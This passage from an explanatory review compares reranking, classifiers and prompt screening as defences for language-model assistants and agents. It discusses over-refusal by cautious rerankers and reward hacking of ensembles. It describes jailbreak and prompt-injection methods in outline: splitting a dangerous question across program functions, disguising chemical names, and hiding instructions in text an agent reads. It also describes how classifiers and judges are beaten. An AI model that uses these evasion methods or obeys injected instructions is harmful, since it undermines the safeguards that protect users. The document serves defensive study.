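which lowers the score of a reply when the models disagree about it. Suppose that three models give one reply 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, and all give another reply 0.6. The averages are 0.7 and 0.6, so a plain average selects the first reply. With λ = 1, the first reply drops to about 0.42 and the second wins. But if all three models wrongly give a reply 0.9, the formula has no disagreement to work with.

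Bukharin and colleagues cite several studies in which ensembles slowed reward hacking without preventing it. In one of their own experiments, disagreement between two reward models had almost no correlation with quality for ordinary replies (−0.05), but a strong negative correlation for replies chosen to mislead one of the models (−0.70). This suggests that disagreement is a useful warning about very unusual replies, but that penalising it among ordinary ones mostly adds noise to the ranking.

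An ensemble helps most when its members make different mistakes. If each of three models overrates 10 per cent of harmful replies and their mistakes are independent, all three will overrate the same harmful reply 0.1 per cent of the time. If they were trained on the same data, they may share most of their mistakes, and the figure could be close to 10 per cent.

Bukharin and colleagues found that replies that misled one large reward model seldom worked on another. Some of this difference was built into the search, because they had deliberately looked for replies on which two reward models disagreed. Someone attacking an ensemble would look for replies that all its members overrate. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that their training method has the same limit, because a reply that both reward models overrate never enters the training data.

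### A filter that people tried to beat

The injury classifier of Ziegler and colleagues was an early attempt to make such a component reliable enough for situations where even one failure is unacceptable. In *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, Redwood Research, which built the classifier, says it originally aimed for a system that, as far as anyone could tell, never produced a continuation in which someone was injured.

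The generator, with 2.7 billion parameters, received three sentences from a story and wrote a fourth. A classifier with 304 million parameters then estimated whether the new sentence added an injury to any character. If so, the system rejected the sentence and drew another. Injury stood in for a catastrophic error because ordinary people can recognise it.

The researchers trained the first classifier on about 166,000 human-labelled examples. In three further rounds, they replaced some of these with examples from attempts to fool earlier classifiers: 1,492 that contractors wrote by hand, 12,514 automatic paraphrases of handwritten examples, and 4,904 that contractors wrote with a software tool. Labellers found an injury in only about a third of the added examples.

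Ziegler and colleagues' final filter rejected any continuation with an estimated probability of injury above 0.18 per cent, including about a quarter of the harmless ones. This hardly affected the quality of the stories. People preferred the filtered continuation to an unfiltered one 49.4 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would mean no difference. But a story can continue harmlessly in many ways, and the researchers caution that such a strict threshold may not work for other tasks.

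They measured the classifier's reliability on ordinary inputs by collecting 100,033 new examples and counting how many of the 2,447 containing an injury it missed. To measure its reliability against deliberate attacks, they timed how long contractors needed to write an injurious example that it accepted.

| Measure | First classifier | After adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries missed on ordinary inputs | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |
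| Average time to beat it without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Average time to beat it with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |

Adversarial training made the classifier about twice as hard to beat, as measured by attack times, but it made no measurable difference on ordinary inputs. The classifier was already missing fewer than one injury in a thousand on those inputs, and with only two failures to count, even a halving of the rate would have been hard to detect.

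The attack times are a poor guide to how often the filter fails in ordinary use. It missed two injuries in 100,033 examples, so someone reading examples at random would find about one miss in every 50,000. At ten seconds per example, that would take about 140 hours. A contractor with the tool could produce such a failure in 26 minutes, even after the training. A developer needs the miss rate to estimate how many accidents to expect, and the attack time to judge whether the effort required would stop an attacker.

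Neither measure covers the whole system. The contractors could write both the story and its continuation, whereas a real attacker would have to get the generator to write a continuation that the classifier misses. Their times therefore apply only to the classifier, and an attack on the complete system could take much longer.

On the other hand, better attackers could do more damage. The examples that beat the later classifiers were often borderline, with text that only implied an injury. When the researchers used the tool themselves, they found more blatant failures, including direct injuries, partly because they searched in different ways. In work by Ganguli and colleagues, Anthropic's staff likewise found a weakness that the paid crowd had missed.

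## When is reranking worth its cost in an assistant?

Choosing among 16 candidates can take 18 times as much computation as returning a single unchecked reply, and the user has to wait while the system compares them. If a developer only wants to block harmful replies, checking a single reply with a classifier takes much less computation, and Anthropic has tested such checks against attackers who knew which defence they faced. Reranking is easier to justify when the developer also wants better replies, or when an assistant is about to do something it can't easily undo.

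### Compute, delay and refusals

A language model performs roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token it reads or writes. If the generator has 8 billion parameters, the reranker has 1 billion, and each reply is 500 tokens long, writing a candidate takes about 8 trillion operations and scoring it takes about 1 trillion.

| Candidates | Generation | Scoring | Total | Compared with one unscored reply |
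|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 TFLOP | 1 TFLOP | 9 TFLOP | 1.1 times |
| 4 | 32 TFLOP | 4 TFLOP | 36 TFLOP | 4.5 times |
| 16 | 128 TFLOP | 16 TFLOP | 144 TFLOP | 18 times |

Generation accounts for eight-ninths of the total compute, so a smaller reranker would save little. The table leaves out the compute needed to read the prompt, which each model can do once for all the candidates. When this is included, generating and scoring 16 candidates for a 1,500-token prompt takes about 5 times as much compute as generating one unscored reply.

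The delay depends less on the number of candidates, because the system can write them in parallel. But most assistants show a reply as they write it, and a reranking system can't show anything until it has finished and compared the candidates. At 50 tokens a second, the user would wait at least 10 seconds for a 500-token reply that could otherwise start to appear almost at once. This wait matters in a conversation, but much less for a report that the assistant prepares in the background.

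Reranking can raise or lower the number of harmless requests that the assistant refuses. Suppose a safety filter wrongly rejects 2 per cent of harmless replies. If its errors were independent, it would reject all four candidates for only about one harmless prompt in six million. In practice, a filter that is too strict about a subject such as bleach may reject all four.

The generator can also refuse harmless requests. If it refuses 5 per cent of the time, a list of 16 independent candidates will contain at least one refusal 56 per cent of the time. A reranker that overvalues caution could therefore refuse far more often than a system that generates only one candidate. A reranker that values helpfulness would usually avoid the refusals, which may be why best-of-64 reduced refusals of harmless questions in Lin and Zhang's test.

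### An early assistant that filtered and ranked

Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022), in *LaMDA*, describe a Google chatbot that generated several candidate replies and removed those whose predicted safety fell below a threshold. It ranked the rest by

3 × P(sensible) + P(specific) + P(interesting)

where each P is the estimated probability that people would describe the reply in that way. A vague reply with probabilities of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1 scores 3.0, while a more specific one with 0.8, 0.7 and 0.4 scores 3.5.

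The same model wrote and rated the candidates. It had already processed each reply while writing it, so rating it took only a few more tokens. Scoring therefore adds very little compute, but generating each candidate still takes compute.

The researchers tested the chatbot on 1,458 messages from conversations in which people had tried to make an earlier version break its safety rules. The baseline was the original model, which generated 16 candidates and chose one by its probability and length.

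| Version with 137 billion parameters | Safe | Sensible | Specific |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 88.0% | 80.2% | 49.8% |
| With safety filter, quality ranking and further training | 94.6% | 92.8% | 77.1% |

The share of unsafe replies fell by more than half. Replies also became more specific in a separate set of ordinary conversations, so the chatbot had not simply become evasive. But Thoppilan and colleagues had also trained the generator on conversations that the model rated highly, and they do not separate the effect of this training from that of the filter.

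Together, the changes mattered more for safety than the model's size. A version with 2 billion parameters, which had also learned to look up facts, gave safe replies 93.8 per cent of the time, compared with 88 per cent for the original model with 137 billion. But the test messages were fixed in advance, so nobody could adapt them to the filter. Thoppilan and colleagues note that most of the people who wrote such messages found common problems but not rare ones.

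### Checking the prompt instead

A system can refuse a dangerous prompt before generating any reply. In *Defense Against the Dark Prompts*, Armstrong, Franklin and colleagues (2025) had a language model judge several times whether a prompt was dangerous or looked like a jailbreak. Each "yes" counted as 2 and each "no" as −1, and the system blocked the prompt if the total was positive, so two "yes" judgements out of five were enough.

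They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet with five judgements per prompt and Llama 3 8B with 25.

| Prompts | Blocked by Claude | Blocked by Llama |
|---|---|---|
| 1,045 successful jailbreaks from Hughes and colleagues | 100% | 100% |
| 1,000 new prompts that had jailbroken Llama 3 8B | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| 159 harmful requests without a jailbreak | 100% | 98.7% |
| 250 normal prompts | 0% | 0.4% |

When judging prompts instead of answering them, Llama recognised nearly all those that had jailbroken it. This supports the idea that judging is easier than resisting manipulation while writing. The random spelling and capitals in these jailbreaks may also have made them easier to spot, since Llama missed two of the plain harmful requests.

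The attack prompts had been selected for their effect on the answering models, and nobody searched for prompts that could also get past the judge. Armstrong and colleagues estimate that screening makes this kind of jailbreak about 500 times harder, but they assume that the judge will keep catching the same share of prompts. The result for normal prompts is imprecise, because even if Claude wrongly blocked 1 per cent of them, it would have an 8 per cent chance of blocking none out of 250.

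Screening can also require substantial compute. The judge explained its reasoning before each vote, so if each explanation ran to 100 tokens, 25 explanations would use as many tokens as five 500-token replies. Armstrong and colleagues found that about 12 judgements worked nearly as well as 25. Unlike reranking, screening lets the assistant show its reply word by word once the prompt has passed.

### Checking a single reply

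Some harmful prompts look innocent until the assistant answers them. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who splits a dangerous question among several functions in a program and asks the assistant to reassemble and answer it. In another kind of attack, the assistant replaces the names of chemicals with harmless terms, so a classifier that reads only the reply may miss the danger.

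Researchers at Anthropic built a classifier that reads the prompt and the reply together. It checks the reply in small batches as the assistant writes it, so the user can start reading before the reply is finished. If the classifier detects harm, it stops the reply, though the user may already have seen the beginning.

They then reduced the computation by checking in two stages. In the final version, a very simple classifier called a linear probe uses the numbers the generator has already computed while writing, and passes suspicious conversations, about 5.5 per cent of the total, to a larger classifier. For a typical open model, Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe needs about 380,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

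| System | Compute relative to the older classifiers | Serious weaknesses found per million attempts | Real requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older classifiers, prompt and reply checked separately | 100% | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both | 150% | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then larger one | 27.8% | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then larger classifier | 3.5% | 5.1 | 0.050% |

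The compute figures compare the classifiers with one another, not with the assistant they protect. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that a first version added 23.7 per cent to the assistant's compute and raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations. If the older classifiers in the table add about as much compute as that version, the newest system adds less than 1 per cent. In the example above, generating and scoring four candidates would add 350 per cent.

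The attackers faced the complete system and tried to find one method that would get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In an estimated 1,736 hours, they found one serious weakness in the newest system, meaning a method that worked on more than five of the questions. No method worked on all eight. The last three systems had two, five and one known serious weaknesses, too few to show which system is hardest to beat. The test covers a narrow range of harms, but it is much more demanding than any of the jailbreak tests of best-of-N.

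Anthropic measured the newest system's refusal rate on real conversations with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025. The paper describes checking one reply, not choosing among several. The assistant could still use reranking for other purposes, so the paper doesn't show how common reranking is in current products.

Because a classifier can only block a reply, not improve it, a developer could draw more candidates whenever it flags one. This would add little computation, since the classifier rarely flags anything. It would help people with harmless requests, but it would also help attackers. Suppose that a prompt makes every candidate harmful and the classifier has an independent 1 per cent chance of missing each one. If the system refuses as soon as it detects harm, the attack succeeds 1 per cent of the time. If it instead draws up to 16 candidates and returns the first that passes, the attack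 succeeds 15 per cent of the time. With only one real request in 2,000 refused, the benefit is unlikely to justify that risk for the most dangerous subjects.

### Longer reasoning and retraining

The developer could instead use the extra compute to let the generator reason for longer before it replies. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya et al., 2025) tested this on OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini. More reasoning made many kinds of attack less successful, and in many cases the success rate approached zero, though there were important exceptions. The models had no special training against these attacks.

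Wu and Xiang (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found that smaller open models could also benefit from more inference-time compute. But when attackers had access to the intermediate reasoning, longer reasoning consistently made the models less robust. Hiding the reasoning only partly solves this, because attackers may be able to extract it or exploit the tools the model uses while reasoning. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that extra compute helps most when a model is already fairly robust. A generator that rarely gives a safe reply under attack may therefore gain little from longer reasoning, just as it gains little from reranking.

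Longer reasoning also causes more delay than reranking for the same number of tokens. Sixteen 500-token candidates written in parallel take about 10 seconds at 50 tokens a second, while 8,000 tokens of reasoning take 160 seconds. But reasoning can help the generator write a better reply, whereas a reranker can only choose among the replies it receives.

The developer can also do the reranking once, during training, by drawing many candidates for each training prompt, keeping the best one, and training the generator to write replies like these. The assistant then needs to generate only one reply per user prompt. Drawing 16 candidates for each of 100,000 training prompts takes 1.6 million generations. An assistant that answers a million prompts a day would need 15 million extra generations daily to use best-of-16, so avoiding them would save more generations than the training data required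 in under three hours, not counting the compute used for training.

In a related method, LaMDA's developers had the model rate 2.5 million turns of existing dialogue, then trained the generator on the best 800,000. A generator trained this way has no second check when a new prompt makes it fail, and it may have learned the reranker's mistakes. In Anthropic's 2022 experiment, reranking resisted attacks better than reinforcement learning, judging by the attackers' own ratings. Training and reranking can be combined, as in Sparrow, but reranking can add less as the generator improves.

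### When the assistant can act

An assistant that sends email or runs programs can do harm before anyone reads its reply. It can compare proposed actions only before carrying one out, so it has to predict their effects unless it can try them in a copy of the environment.

In *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents*, Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured how many tokens it takes to compare actions at every step. They used Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 tasks that an agent completes by typing commands into a computer. A generator proposed several actions, and a second language model, the reranker, read them all and chose one to carry out. The results combine data from two rerankers, and the token counts include everything the generator and reranker wrote.

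| Generator | Actions compared | Tasks completed | Attempts that ran out of time | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K2-Horizon | 1 | 73.3% | 0% | 1 times |
| K2-Horizon | 4 | 77.9% | 0.4% | 3.6 to 3.9 times |
| K2-Horizon | 8 | 76.7% | 1.5% | 5.6 to 6.3 times |
| Qwen3.6 | 1 | 47.5% | 2.0% | 1 times |
| Qwen3.6 | 4 | 52.8% | 2.7% | 5.2 to 5.7 times |
| Qwen3.6 | 8 | 55.2% | 4.4% | 8.2 to 8.7 times |

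The agents completed more tasks and needed 40 to 50 per cent fewer steps, which offset part of the cost. Even so, more attempts ran past the eight-hour limit. With K2-Horizon, comparing eight actions cost much more than comparing four and gave no further improvement.

Both rerankers were stronger models than the generators. One of them, Kimi-K3, completes about 88 per cent of these tasks when used as the agent, though with different supporting software. A developer who can afford to run it at every step should therefore consider using it as the agent instead.

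Giving an agent feedback on a single proposed action may also work better than choosing among several. *Reinforced Agent* (2026) reports an average success rate of 48.7 per cent for the agent alone on a test of customer-service tasks. Two versions that selected among five actions averaged 47.3 and 52.5 per cent, while two that received feedback instead averaged 55.8 and 52.9 per cent. Neither this test nor Terminal-Bench included an attacker.

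The main attack on such agents is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page, email or other text that the agent reads. The proposed actions may then all serve the attacker because they follow from the same contaminated text, which the reranker may also read. *Agent-Editing World Model* (2026) instructs its reranker to treat tool outputs and the candidates as untrusted data and to ignore any request in them to favour a candidate. Such instructions may help, but a language model can fail to follow them.

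*PROVISO* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested selection under prompt injection. In one test, the system chose between two complete attempts at a task, made by agents with different defences. One agent removed suspicious instructions from the text it read. Because the defences differed, the two attempts were less likely to fail together than two samples from one agent. A small network trained on the outcomes of earlier attempts estimated which attempt was better.

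| Choice | Attacked tasks completed safely, out of 2,516 |
|---|---|
| Always the first agent | 2,066 |
| Always the second agent | 2,034 |
| The network's choice | 2,147 |

Selecting between agents led to 81 more safely completed tasks than using the better agent alone. The improvement was in usefulness, because attackers rarely succeeded even without it. They achieved their goal in 0.28 per cent of cases with selection, compared with 0.20 and 0.32 per cent in separate tests of the two kinds of defence. Yan and colleagues did not test attacks designed to mislead their network.

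Their method also requires the system to run both attempts in a copy of the environment before carrying one out for real. A developer can copy a test inbox, but usually not a bank or another person's computer. Bhandari and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing actions before running any of them, but they have to guess the actions' effects.

Removing the malicious text deals with the shared cause more directly. *ActGuard* (2026) describes a system that checks an action before carrying it out. If the system confirms that some text is malicious, it hides that text and has the agent propose a new action, which it checks again. This takes extra generations only when the system finds a problem, and the new proposal no longer depends on the hidden text.
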